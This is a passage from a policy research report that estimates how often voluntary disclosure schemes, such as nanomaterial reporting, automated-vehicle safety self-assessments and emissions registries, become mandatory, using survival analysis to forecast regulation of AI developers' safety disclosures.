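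Britain opened a voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials on 22 September 2006 and closed it two years later, as planned. It received 11 submissions, nine from industry and two from universities. No mandate followed immediately. In June 2009 the UK Government (2009) said that there was no evidence of actual harm from nanomaterials and that much existing law already applied to them. A partial mandate came in December 2018, when the European Union amended its chemicals law to require specific information on nanomaterials. Britain kept this requirement after leaving the EU. It applies only to companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year.

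In the United States, the EPA launched its own voluntary programme on 28 January 2008. It had contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. A basic part asked companies for information they already had, and an in-depth part asked them to help produce new test data. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) gives the response by December 2008:

- 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials in the basic part.
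- Very few submissions included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment.
- Four companies had joined the in-depth part.

The EPA called the programme a success, but estimated that companies had not reported about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. This is a rough estimate based on two product databases not designed for the purpose. The EPA also concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test" their materials, and said it would consider using its legal powers.

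In *Nano reporting goes mandatory*, Denison (2009), a scientist at an environmental advocacy group, argued that the voluntary phase of nano reporting "may have run its course". Denison pointed to planned mandates in France and Canada and to a compulsory request for data in California. But Canada's plan stalled, and the EPA did not propose a rule until April 2015, about five years after its voluntary programme closed.

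The EPA issued the final rule on 12 January 2017, eight days before a new president took office. It used a power it already had under the Toxic Substances Control Act, so it did not need a new law from Congress (EPA 2017). The new administration postponed the start from May to 14 August 2017, and companies already making the materials had another year after that to report.

The rule requires a one-time report of information that a company has or can reasonably obtain. It exempts small companies and information already submitted under the voluntary programme. It does not require testing, so it made only the basic part of the programme mandatory, not the in-depth part.

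France went straight to a mandate. A law of July 2010 created the duty to report, and a decree of 17 February 2012 set the details. From 1 January 2013, companies that made, imported or distributed at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year had to declare it. More than 930 had done so by the end of June, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *France Assesses Mandatory Reporting of Nanomaterials*. That was far more than had joined the British and American voluntary schemes combined, though the comparison exaggerates the effect of compulsion because French distributors had to report too. But declarations tripled to 10,417 in the second year, according to JD Supra, so many companies had probably missed the first round.

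### Automated vehicles

In September 2016, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked developers of automated vehicles to send it letters on 15 safety topics. On 12 September 2017, it replaced this request with the voluntary safety self-assessment, a public document in which a developer explains how it deals with 12 topics, such as cybersecurity and crash protection. NHTSA does not approve these documents, and a developer can test on public roads without publishing one. The self-assessments closely resemble the frontier safety frameworks that AI developers publish.

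In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, recommended in November 2019 that NHTSA make its voluntary safety self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them. About 16 companies had published one by then, while more than 60 held permits to test in California. NHTSA did not adopt the recommendation, and the self-assessments still appear to be voluntary.

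Instead, on 29 June 2021, NHTSA ordered about a hundred manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated vehicles or advanced driver-assistance systems. Like the EPA, it relied on an existing law, which lets it demand information when looking for safety defects. The order applied to crashes in which the system had been in use within the previous 30 seconds, whether or not the system was at fault. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day. In about the first ten months, they reported 130 crashes of automated vehicles and 392 involving driver assistance.

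NHTSA has amended the order three times. The latest version, which took effect on 16 June 2025, gives companies five days to report serious crashes and no longer requires them to report some less serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems. In September 2024, the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million because its reports had omitted that one of its vehicles dragged a pedestrian after a crash.

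The 2021 order requires reports of automated-vehicle crashes, while the voluntary self-assessments that began in 2017 describe a developer's safety practices. The order therefore did not make the self-assessments mandatory, and the gap of under four years between them does not show how quickly a voluntary scheme became mandatory. No organised national scheme for voluntary crash reports preceded the order, although California had required companies testing automated vehicles to report collisions since 2014.

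### Punishment, legal authority and participation

The threat of punishment best explains why aviation reporting stayed voluntary. Pilots report partly because the FAA could otherwise penalise them, and it can offer immunity only because it has rules to enforce. A regulator with no rules for AI developers could offer them much less in return for candour. Fear of punishment explains little about nanomaterial reporting, where companies mostly had to describe their products and processes rather than admit mistakes.

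The EPA and NHTSA had the legal authority to act without waiting for Congress, but that did not guarantee they would act quickly. Throughout its voluntary programme, the EPA had the power to require reports, yet it took nine years to adopt a rule. An agency can also narrow or delay such a rule without Congress, as both agencies later did.

Participation is the hardest of the three to interpret. The many reports filed in aviation weaken the case for compulsion, while the poor response to the EPA's scheme gave the agency a reason to consider its legal powers. But Britain's scheme got an even poorer response and no immediate mandate followed, and NHTSA left self-assessments voluntary when few developers had published them. In greenhouse gas reporting, high participation came before a mandate. Low participation therefore seems to give regulators an argument for acting when they already want to,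 rather than making them act.

### The dates for each spell

| Who reports what | Start | Enactment | Application | First enforcement | Years from start to enactment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pilots and other aviation staff, safety incidents | 15 April 1976 | None | None | None | 50, still running |
| US chemical companies, Responsible Care | October 1989 | None | None | None | 37, still running |
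| UK companies, nanomaterials | 22 September 2006 | December 2018, larger quantities only | 1 January 2020 | Not established | 12 |
| US companies, existing information on nanomaterials | 28 January 2008 | 12 January 2017 | 14 August 2017 | Not established | 9 |
| US companies, new tests of nanomaterials | 28 January 2008 | No general duty | None | None | Scheme closed after about 2 |
| French companies, nanomaterials | No organised scheme | July 2010; decree 17 February 2012 | 1 January 2013 | Not established | 0 |
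| US automated-vehicle developers, safety self-assessments | 12 September 2017 | None | None | None | 9, still running |
| US automated-vehicle companies, crashes | No organised national scheme | 29 June 2021 | July 2021 | By September 2024 | 0 |

The nanomaterial periods include years when companies had neither a voluntary scheme to join nor a specific duty to report, about ten years in Britain and about seven in America. Aviation reports come from individuals rather than companies, and Responsible Care is mainly a code of conduct, so neither closely matches the documents that AI developers publish. The vehicle self-assessments are the closest match of these schemes, and they have stayed voluntary despite a death and an official recommendation to make them compulsory.

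## What base rate do these cases give?

Of 20 voluntary disclosure schemes with usable dates, 14 became mandatory. About one in five did so within ten years, and about half within 21 years. That works out to an annual chance of between 2 and 7 percent, depending mainly on whether the sample includes schemes from before 1990.

No earlier study seems to have measured how often voluntary disclosure becomes mandatory or how long that takes. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compared 18 disclosure policies, including company accounts and restaurant hygiene grades, to see whether disclosure works, but nearly all of them were already law. In early 2025, Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* called voluntary commitments a stage in "a well-established process" that can end in binding rules, but gave no figures for how often or how quickly it does.

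### Which cases count

Each spell starts when an organised scheme or standing request first covers several firms. It ends when a disclosure duty on the same kind of firm is enacted in the same jurisdiction, or in December 2026 if no such duty has been enacted by then, in which case the spell is censored. For doctors and pilots, the same rule applies to individual professionals instead of firms.

This rule excludes several cases from the earlier sections:

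- mandates with no organised scheme before them, such as California's breach law and France's nanomaterial declarations;
- long exemptions during which nobody ran a scheme, such as the 30 years for over-the-counter companies;
- American makers of drugs and dietary supplements, because the voluntary reports did not come from manufacturers;
- California's climate-risk law, SB 261, which a court has suspended and which covers many of the same companies as SB 253.

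The clock keeps running if a scheme closes before any mandate arrives, as both nanomaterials schemes did.

| Who discloses what | Start | Enactment | Application | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California facilities, emissions | About 2002 | September 2006 | 2009 | 4 | Converted |
| UK largest companies, climate risk | June 2017 | January 2022 | April 2022 | 4.5 | Converted |
| UK organisations outside telecoms, data breaches | About 2008 | April 2016 | May 2018 | 8 | Converted |
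| US companies, existing information on nanomaterials | January 2008 | January 2017 | August 2017 | 9 | Converted |
| US automated-vehicle developers, safety self-assessments | September 2017 | None | None | 9 | Censored |
| UK listed companies, emissions | About 2002 | August 2013 | September 2013 | 11 | Converted |
| US facilities, emissions | 1995 | December 2007 | January 2010 | 12 | Converted |
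| UK companies, nanomaterials | September 2006 | December 2018 | January 2020 | 12 | Converted |
| US listed companies, cyber incidents | October 2011 | July 2023 | December 2023 | 12 | Converted |
| US food makers, nutrition labels | 1973 | November 1990 | May 1994 | 17 | Converted |
| US companies, new tests of nanomaterials | January 2008 | None | None | 18 | Censored |
| Large companies in California, emissions | About 2002 | October 2023 | November 2026 | 21 | Converted |
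| US listed companies, emissions and climate risk | About 2002 | March 2024 | Never | 22 | Converted, or censored at 24 |
| US critical infrastructure, cyber incidents | May 1998 | March 2022 | Not yet | 24 | Converted, or censored at 28 |
| US chemical companies, Responsible Care | October 1989 | None | None | 37 | Censored |
| US pilots and other aviation staff, safety incidents | April 1976 | None | None | 50 | Censored |
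| UK registered public companies, balance sheets | July 1856 | August 1907 | July 1908 | 51 | Converted |
| UK doctors, drug reactions | 1964 | None | None | 62 | Censored |
| US companies on the New York exchange, accounts | 1866 | June 1934 | October 1934 | 68 | Converted |
| US doctors, drug reactions | 1954 | None | None | 72 | Censored |

Two rows, the SEC's climate rule and the law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, could be counted as conversions or not, because no company has yet had to comply with either. The main calculations count both as conversions. The climate rule's fate is still open, since Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit* reports that investor advocates question whether the SEC can legally repeal it.

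### Why the median of the finished cases misleads

The 14 schemes that became mandatory took a median of 12 years to do so. That is too short as a forecast for a new scheme because it leaves out the six schemes that are still voluntary. Four of those six have already been voluntary for longer than 12 of the 14 were before they became mandatory.

Recent schemes make the problem worse because they can count towards the median only if they became mandatory quickly. Two of the schemes in the table began in 2017. Britain's climate risk scheme became mandatory after four and a half years and is included in the median, but the United States' automated vehicle scheme is left out because it is still voluntary after nine years.

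### The chance per year

The simplest way to include the unfinished cases is to count all the time that schemes spent voluntary. The 14 that converted were voluntary for a total of 275.5 years, and the other six have been voluntary for 248 years so far. The crude hazard rate, or average chance of conversion per year, is the number of conversions divided by the total:

14 ÷ (275.5 + 248) = 14 ÷ 523.5 = 0.027, or 2.7 percent a year.

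If the two duties that have never applied count as still running, there are 12 conversions in 529.5 years, or 2.3 percent a year.

The chance that a scheme converts within k years is then 1 − exp(−hazard × k). The formula is exponential because a scheme can convert only once, so each year's chance applies only to the schemes that have not yet converted. At the higher rate, the chance of converting within ten years is 1 − exp(−0.27), or about 23 percent.

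| Period | 14 conversions | 12 conversions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 13% | 11% |
| 10 years | 23% | 20% |
| 20 years | 41% | 36% |

This formula assumes that a scheme is as likely to convert in its first year as in its fiftieth. It also gives a lot of weight to a few very old schemes. The schemes for doctors and pilots account for three of the 20 spells but 184 of the 523.5 years.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

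The Kaplan–Meier method avoids the assumption of a constant rate. Medical researchers use it to estimate how many patients survive for a given time when some are still alive at the end of a study. For disclosure schemes, "survival" means staying voluntary. The formula is

S(t) = ∏(1 − d/n),

where S(t) is the estimated share of schemes still voluntary after t years. At each length at which a conversion occurred, n is the number of schemes still voluntary and under observation just before that point, and d is the number that converted at it. The symbol ∏ means that all the terms up to time t are multiplied together. As *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for medical researchers, explains, each case contributes to the estimate for as long as it is known to be free of the event.

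| Years | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 1 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 4.5 | 19 | 1 | 0.947 | 0.900 |
| 8 | 18 | 1 | 0.944 | 0.850 |
| 9 | 17 | 1 | 0.941 | 0.800 |
| 11 | 15 | 1 | 0.933 | 0.747 |
| 12 | 14 | 3 | 0.786 | 0.587 |
| 17 | 11 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.533 |
| 21 | 9 | 1 | 0.889 | 0.474 |
| 22 | 8 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.415 |
| 24 | 7 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.356 |
| 51 | 4 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.267 |
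| 68 | 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.133 |

All 20 schemes stayed voluntary for at least four years. One converted at four years, so 95 percent remained voluntary. Between the lines for 9 and 11 years, n falls by two although only one scheme converted. The other, the automated-vehicle scheme, is only nine years old. We don't know whether it will still be voluntary after 11 years, so it leaves the calculation without counting as a conversion.

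The estimated share still voluntary is 80 percent after ten years and 53 percent after 20. It drops below half at 21 years, so the median is 21 years instead of 12. Counting the two unapplied duties as still running does not change the estimates before the 22-year line. The last two lines are not very reliable, because the final one is based on two schemes, one of which began in 1866.

### How far the result depends on the choice of cases

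Several start dates are debatable, and some fields contribute many more spells than others, so the next table repeats the calculations with different choices. The row for later start dates counts the New York exchange from its listing agreements of about 1900, climate disclosure by US listed companies from the SEC's 2010 guidance, and American doctors from 1960.

| Cases included | Spells | Conversions | Crude hazard per year | Converted within 10 years | Converted within 20 years | Median, years |
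|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 14 | 2.7% | 20% | 47% | 21 |
| All, unapplied duties still running | 20 | 12 | 2.3% | 20% | 47% | 21 |
| All, later start dates | 20 | 14 | 2.9% | 20% | 52% | 17 |
| Without doctors and pilots | 17 | 14 | 4.1% | 24% | 55% | 17 |
| Schemes since 1990 only | 13 | 11 | 6.6% | 31% | 65% | 12 |
| Without emissions and climate risk | 14 | 8 | 1.8% | 14% | 38% | 51 |
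| Without company accounts | 18 | 12 | 3.0% | 22% | 52% | 17 |
| Without drug reactions | 18 | 14 | 3.6% | 22% | 52% | 17 |
| Without data breaches and cyber incidents | 17 | 11 | 2.3% | 18% | 43% | 21 |
| Without nanomaterials | 17 | 12 | 2.5% | 18% | 43% | 22 |

The median time to conversion depends heavily on the emissions and climate cases, which supply six of the 14 conversions. Without them, it rises to 51 years. The share of schemes converting within ten years is steadier, ranging from 14 to 31 percent, so these cases are a safer basis for forecasting the next decade than for forecasting when half of all schemes will have converted.

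Leaving out drug makers makes little difference. Counting them as a case where disclosure became mandatory after eight years would raise the share of cases that became mandatory within ten years from 20 to 24 percent.

The base rate depends most on the period chosen. Schemes that began since 1990 became mandatory at a rate of 6.6 percent a year, more than twice the overall rate. Many of them concerned climate, but the rate since 1990 is still 5.4 percent without the emissions and climate cases. Governments may have become quicker to turn voluntary schemes into law, perhaps because more agencies now have the power to write disclosure rules.

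But part of the difference probably comes from how cases get noticed. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, ran into a similar problem with recent AI bills. A bill's adoption is visible immediately, but its failure is clear only when the legislature adjourns. The problem is worse for voluntary schemes because they have no deadline after which they officially count as having failed to become law.

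*Full Disclosure* describes a case that a search for disclosure mandates would probably miss. In 1999, the Institute of Medicine called for hospitals to disclose serious medical errors publicly, but a bill that followed in Congress never left committee. In 2005, Congress instead set up a framework for hospitals to report errors voluntarily and confidentially.

### Why the rate changes as schemes age

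The 14 conversions did not come at an even pace:

- In schemes' first ten years there were four conversions in 184.5 years at risk, or 2.2 percent a year.
- Between ten and 25 years there were eight in 149 years, or 5.4 percent a year.
- After 25 years there were two in 190 years, or 1.1 percent a year.

Conversions start slowly because regulators usually give a voluntary scheme time to work and then need more time to write a law. The rate can later decline simply because the group mixes schemes that convert easily with schemes that hardly ever do, even if no individual scheme becomes less likely to convert as it ages.

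Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, show how this works with an imaginary drug trial. Half the patients have an unknown genetic risk factor and a constant hazard of death of 0.5. The other half have a constant hazard of 0.1. At first, the average hazard in the untreated group is 0.3. High-risk patients die sooner, so by time 5 only 21 of the 173 expected survivors have the risk factor. The average hazard has then fallen to about 0.15, although no patient's hazard has changed.

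Disclosure schemes are probably a mixture of ones that are easy to make mandatory and ones that are hard. Emissions reporting by large factories was fairly easy to mandate, while reporting by doctors was not. The schemes that are still voluntary after 50 years are mostly like the doctors'. The political scientist Nelson Polsby found a comparable split in a study of American policy innovations. According to Kirkus Reviews, he distinguished "acute" innovations, which go quickly from idea to execution, from "incubated" ones.

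An average rate is limited in what it can show about any one scheme. A similar objection once held back research on how American states copy one another's laws. Boehmke and Skinner (2012) recount that Gray examined 12 policy areas in 1973 and found that patterns of adoption differed so much that it seemed doubtful a single score could measure how innovative a state was. An average across food labels, pilots and nanomaterials has the same weakness. It gives a starting estimate for a new scheme about which little is known, and that estimate should be adjusted as evidence about the scheme comes in.

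### How wide the uncertainty is

Twenty cases is a very small sample. Fung and colleagues counted 133 disclosure policies of this type that the US federal government adopted from 1996 to 2005, according to The American Prospect's *Sunlight Solution*. None of the 14 conversions dates from those years. Many of the 133 policies may not have followed a voluntary scheme, but the count suggests that the sample misses much of the field.

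Statistical software usually expresses the uncertainty of a Kaplan–Meier estimate with Greenwood's formula. That formula understates the error in small samples, and heavy censoring can make the estimate itself unreliable, as *Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the Kaplan–Meier Survival Function* warns. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* describes an alternative from the statistician Richard Peto, which is simple enough to work by hand. It asks how many fully observed cases would carry the same information:

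effective sample size = (n − d) ÷ S(t).

For ten years, the latest conversion is at nine years, so the effective sample size is (17 − 1) ÷ 0.80 = 20. For 20 years, it is (11 − 1) ÷ 0.533, or about 19. Wilson's method, a standard way to put a margin of error around a proportion, then gives these 95 percent intervals:

| Period | Estimated share converted | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20% | 8% to 42% |
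| 20 years | 47% | 27% to 68% |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they were calculated as if each scheme's outcome were independent of the others'. Three of the spells began with the same event, CDP's first request for emissions data in about 2002. Two of the three British conversions since 2016 came from European Union laws. A political shift in Brussels or California can end several spells at once, or prolong them all.

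If the 20 spells contain only as much information as ten independent ones, the interval for ten years widens to between 6 and 51 percent. Ten is a guess, but it does not seem too pessimistic, because the table covers only nine separate fields.

The calculation also treats every conversion as permanent. American facilities count as converted in 2007, although Santarsiero reports that the EPA has been trying to dismantle the programme. Britain repealed its first mandate for company accounts after 12 years. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure systems were more likely to weaken over time than to improve. A duty is therefore a little less likely to be in force on a given future date than to have been enacted by then.

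### The range for a forecast

A reasonable range for a typical voluntary scheme's chance of becoming mandatory is 2 to 7 percent a year. The lower end is close to the rate excluding the emissions and climate cases, and the upper end is close to the rate for schemes since 1990. Four percent is a sensible central figure because it is about the rate excluding the schemes for doctors and pilots, who have little in common with AI developers.

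| Annual hazard | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 4% | 18% | 33% |
| 7% | 30% | 50% |

The results for young schemes offer a rough check on the central estimate of 18 percent. All 20 schemes were still voluntary after three years, which is about the present age of the AI companies' 2023 commitments. Three of them (15 percent) became mandatory in the next five years. All three were among the 13 schemes that began after 1990, so the share for that group is 23 percent. The central estimate lies between these two figures.

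The ten-year figures are more likely too high than too low. At a constant rate of 7 percent a year, half of schemes would become mandatory within ten years, but only 31 percent of those since 1990 did. Many of the rest became mandatory at 11 or 12 years, and a constant rate spreads those cases over the earlier years.

Each of these percentages applies to one kind of disclosure in one jurisdiction. The chance is higher that at least one of several governments makes a disclosure mandatory, and lower that a particular government makes several disclosures mandatory at once.

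### From enactment to application

The gap between enactment and application ranged from under two months to more than three years, and two of the 14 duties have never applied.

| Time from enactment to application | Duties |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | UK listed companies' emissions; UK climate risk; New York exchange companies' accounts; US listed companies' cyber incidents |
| 6 to 18 months | US nanomaterials; UK balance sheets; UK nanomaterials |
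| 2 to 4 years | US facilities' emissions; UK data breaches; California facilities' emissions; emissions of large companies in California; US nutrition labels |
| Not yet applied | US critical infrastructure's cyber incidents, nearly 5 years so far; SEC climate rule |

The 12 duties that have begun to apply took a median of about one year. Including the two that haven't raises the median to between one and two years, for the same reason that including the unfinished schemes lengthened the earlier estimate.

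Much of the variation depends on who writes the detailed rules. In five cases, a legislature passed a law and firms had to wait for an agency to fill in the details. Four of these duties took two to three and a half years to apply, and the fifth, for critical infrastructure, has taken nearly five years so far. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 was much faster, although it also left important details to a new agency.

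Two other mandates that Fung and colleagues describe show how much preparation matters. Los Angeles County adopted public hygiene grades for restaurants on 16 December 1997, and the duty took effect a month later. Health inspectors were already scoring the restaurants, so the county only had to make owners display the result. In 1996, Congress required water suppliers to send customers annual reports on contamination, but the duty did not begin until October 1999.

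When an agency acts under powers it already has, the lag between adopting a rule and applying it can look misleadingly short. The EPA's nanomaterials rule applied seven months after the agency adopted it, but the agency had proposed it almost two years before adoption. The time spent writing the rule comes before adoption, so it lengthens the voluntary spell instead of the lag.

To forecast when firms must comply, it therefore seems reasonable to add less than a year to the enactment date if the law already contains the details, and about three years if an agency still has to write them.

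## What makes a mandate come sooner or later?

A typical voluntary scheme has a 2 to 7 percent chance of becoming mandatory each year, but the chance is higher for some schemes. Five conditions might bring a mandate sooner: a disaster or scandal, an earlier law elsewhere, large firms asking for a single rule, a voluntary standard that legislators can copy, and a regulator that already has the power to act. Voluntary disclosure may itself delay a mandate by weakening the demand for one.

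The table compares the five conditions with the 20 schemes used to calculate the base rate. A scheme that became mandatory supports a condition only if its history links that condition to the mandate. A scheme that is still voluntary counts against any condition that was present.

| Condition | Supporting cases, of 14 that became mandatory | Opposing cases, of 6 still voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster or scandal | 2 | 5 |
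| Earlier law elsewhere | 2 | 3 |
| Large firms asking for one rule | 1 | 0 |
| Voluntary standard ready to copy | 5 | 5 |
| Regulator with existing power | 5 | 2 |

Many of these classifications are debatable. Four of the 14 mandates each support two conditions, and three support none: emissions reporting by American facilities, and Britain's rules on nanomaterials and balance sheets.

### Disasters and bills already written

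The best-known theory of why some proposals become law comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). According to Cairney and Jones's *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (2016), he argued that major change needs three things at once: attention to a problem, a workable solution, and politicians with the motive and opportunity to adopt it. These three coincide only briefly, in what Kingdon called a window of opportunity. Attention can shift quickly, but a solution takes years to develop, so advocates prepare one in advance and wait for a problem it fits. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that the strongest proposals are also easy to implement.

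A disaster can create an opportunity to pass a mandate. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined such "focusing events", which are sudden and harmful and become known to the public and policymakers at the same time.

Several disclosure laws fit this theory well. Senator Kefauver had introduced a drug bill before the thalidomide disaster, and California's breach bill predated the theft of the state's payroll data. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002) describes a similar sequence for toxic chemicals. Labour and community groups had been campaigning for a decade for a right to know about local hazards when the Bhopal leak occurred in 1984. Two years later, Congress required manufacturers to report their toxic releases. The disaster helps explain why the law passed when it did, and a proposal was available by then because of the campaign.

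Only two of the 14 mandates in the table clearly followed a disaster: company accounts after the 1929 crash, and incident reporting by critical infrastructure after the Colonial Pipeline attack. Disasters were more common among the schemes that stayed voluntary, four of which began in response to one. An air crash led to NASA's reporting scheme, Bhopal to Responsible Care, thalidomide to Britain's Yellow Card, and deaths from chloramphenicol to voluntary reporting by American doctors. In a fifth case, the regulator left safety self-assessments voluntary even after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian.

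A single disaster can produce a mandate for one kind of information and a voluntary scheme for another. After Bhopal, American chemical companies had to report their emissions, but their safety practices remained subject to an industry code.

Histories of disclosure laws rarely mention disasters that led to no law. Research that starts from the disasters avoids this problem, and its results are discouraging for the theory that disasters prompt laws. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined policies for reducing disaster risk in 85 countries. It compared each country's progress between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number and severity of the floods, storms and other hazards it had suffered in the first period, relative to its own past. Countries that had suffered more did not improve their policies more, and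 may have improved them slightly less. Policy barely changed in either Australia, where deaths were nearly three times the long-term average, or Canada, where they were less than half of it.

The study relied on governments' ratings of their own progress, and it covered preparations for natural hazards rather than duties on companies. It also can't rule out that a rare, shocking event has an effect that a bad run of storms does not.

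Mass shootings are closer to Birkland's idea of a focusing event. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, found that state legislators introduced 15 percent more firearm bills after a mass shooting. But the shootings had no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened gun restrictions, and in states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number that loosened them doubled. Shootings drew legislators' attention to guns, but what legislators did next depended on which party was in power.

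### Laws that others copy

Breach notification is the best evidence that one law leads to others. No state followed California for two years, then the other 49 did, and states with more identity theft did not act sooner. One government might copy another for several reasons. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) studied smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence that cities learned from earlier adopters, competed economically with their neighbours, imitated larger cities and responded to coercion by state governments.

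It is less clear whether local laws make a higher level of government act. Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, set out two opposing possibilities:

- **Snowball effect:** Local laws show that a policy is popular and workable, which encourages the state to adopt it. Restaurant owners in a city with a smoking ban may also want a statewide ban so that they do not lose customers to the next town.
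- **Pressure valve effect:** The people who care most about smoking get local bans and stop campaigning, so the state feels less pressure to act.

They found that local laws were more likely to lead to a statewide law in states with strong health advocates and in those with more professional legislatures, meaning better-paid members, larger staffs and longer sessions.

Congress is a highly professional legislature, so by the same reasoning state disclosure laws should often lead to federal ones. Illinois, California and Massachusetts, for example, had lending disclosure rules before Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, which made banks report where they lent. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007), in *Transparency Policies*, say that disclosure rules have often begun as state and local experiments. But state breach notification laws seem instead to have relieved the pressure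 for a federal law, since Congress has not followed the states.

Copying across borders is also unreliable. The United States has not followed France's reporting duty for doctors or the European Union's for pilots.

### Firms that want a single rule

Disclosure laws usually impose costs on a few well-organised firms and spread the benefits among many people who barely notice them. The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought it might seem "astonishing" that such regulation ever passes. It passes more easily when the firms are divided.

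Fung and colleagues found such a split over nutrition labels. Food processors eventually supported a federal law because they preferred it to a growing number of conflicting state rules, and some may have expected labels to help them sell healthier products. Public health groups wanted a national label too, so the two sides could work together.

Businesses also wanted a single national rule on breach notification, but the dispute over whether it should preempt state rules blocked it. Industry support therefore seems to help most when the national rule is at least as strict as the state rules it replaces.

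A disclosure law is hard to pass when those who would have to disclose are united against it, as happened with medical errors. In a 1999 report, the Institute of Medicine estimated that errors killed at least 44,000 Americans a year and called for hospitals to disclose serious ones. Two weeks later, 51 percent of people polled had heard of the report. Members of Congress introduced at least seven bills, but within months opposition from hospitals and doctors, who feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations, had produced a stalemate. Patients had no comparable organisation to push for disclosure.

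### Ready standards and existing powers

Five mandates took much of their content from a voluntary standard: the two California emissions laws, the two British climate rules and the SEC's suspended climate rule, which drew on the TCFD's recommendations. The schemes behind them took a median of 11 years to become mandatory, compared with 12 for the other nine schemes. If having a standard ready speeds up a mandate, the effect is too small to see in this sample.

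The sample is also poorly suited to showing whether a ready standard brings a mandate sooner, because nearly every organised scheme has a form, code or list of topics that a legislature could copy. Five of the six schemes that stayed voluntary had one. The exception is the EPA's request for new tests of nanomaterials, where companies still had to produce the data. A ready standard is also not essential, since California passed its breach law and France its nanomaterials law without a voluntary scheme to copy. A ready standard seems to affect what a law requires more than when it passes.

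A regulator that already has the power to require disclosure can do so without waiting for a new law. Five schemes became mandatory this way: the EPA's nanomaterials rule, the SEC's rules on cyber incidents and climate, and the two sets of British climate regulations. Among schemes that began since 1990, those made mandatory this way took a median of 11 years, and the others took 12. The gap is wider across all periods, at 11 years for these five and 17 for the other nine, but the nine include schemes from the nineteenth century, when few such regulators existed.

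Unclear authority can also delay a mandate. It may have delayed the one for nutrition labels, which the FDA was not sure it could require. But regulators that have authority do not always act, as with the schemes for nanomaterial testing and vehicle self-assessments.

### How voluntary action can forestall a law

Firms may disclose voluntarily because they hope to avoid a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a contest between firms and consumers. To get a law, consumers must organise and lobby, which is costly. Firms move first, and can regulate themselves enough that a campaign is no longer worth the cost.

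Suppose a disclosure law would be worth 100 to consumers and cost firms 60, and a campaign for it would cost consumers 30.

1. If firms disclose nothing, consumers gain 100 − 30 = 70 by campaigning, so they campaign and get the law.
2. If firms voluntarily disclose information worth 75 to consumers, the law would add only 25. That is less than the cost of the campaign, so consumers do not campaign.
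3. If the voluntary disclosure costs firms 35, they save 25 compared with the law. Consumers are better off too, because they get 75 instead of 70.

In this model, firms deter consumers from entering politics by giving them most of what they want, whereas a business usually deters a rival by making it less profitable to enter the market.

The model predicts delay when campaigning is expensive and voluntary disclosure is nearly as good as the law would be, and a mandate when either condition changes. If a scandal raised the value of the law to 150, the law would add 75 to the value of what firms already disclose, and consumers would campaign. They would also campaign if an established advocacy group cut the cost from 30 to 20, or if firms promised information worth 75 but delivered only 40.

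Maxwell and colleagues tested the model with data on toxic chemical releases in the United States. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, since people who already belong to a group are easier to organise. Firms reduced their releases more where membership had increased.

This supports the first half of the argument, that a threat of regulation makes firms act, but it does not show that their action prevented a law. Membership may also rise where customers and employees care more about pollution, which could put pressure on firms even without any prospect of regulation. And the test concerned emissions, which firms already had to report, so it provides little evidence on whether firms would disclose more to avoid a mandate.

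The case histories offer little support for the second half of the model. Union leaders began voluntary reforms after Senate hearings in 1957 revealed corruption, but Congress still passed a disclosure law in 1959. California's voluntary emissions registry helped provide the content of a mandate. The poor response to Britain's nanomaterials scheme did not lead to an immediate law. That could fit the model if few people cared enough to campaign, but it is easy to come up with such an explanation afterwards.

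Firms can also act voluntarily to encourage regulation. Innes and Sam (2008) list several reasons for cutting pollution voluntarily, including to bring about stricter standards that raise competitors' costs. A company that already publishes expensive test results might similarly want a law that makes its rivals do the same.

Political opposition may also cause both the voluntary scheme and the lack of a law. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers agreements in which a government offers firms modest help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. Governments may turn to these weak tools when opposition has already made an environmental tax impossible. A long voluntary phase would then be a sign of strong opposition, and ending the scheme would not bring a law sooner.

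### Which explanations have the best evidence

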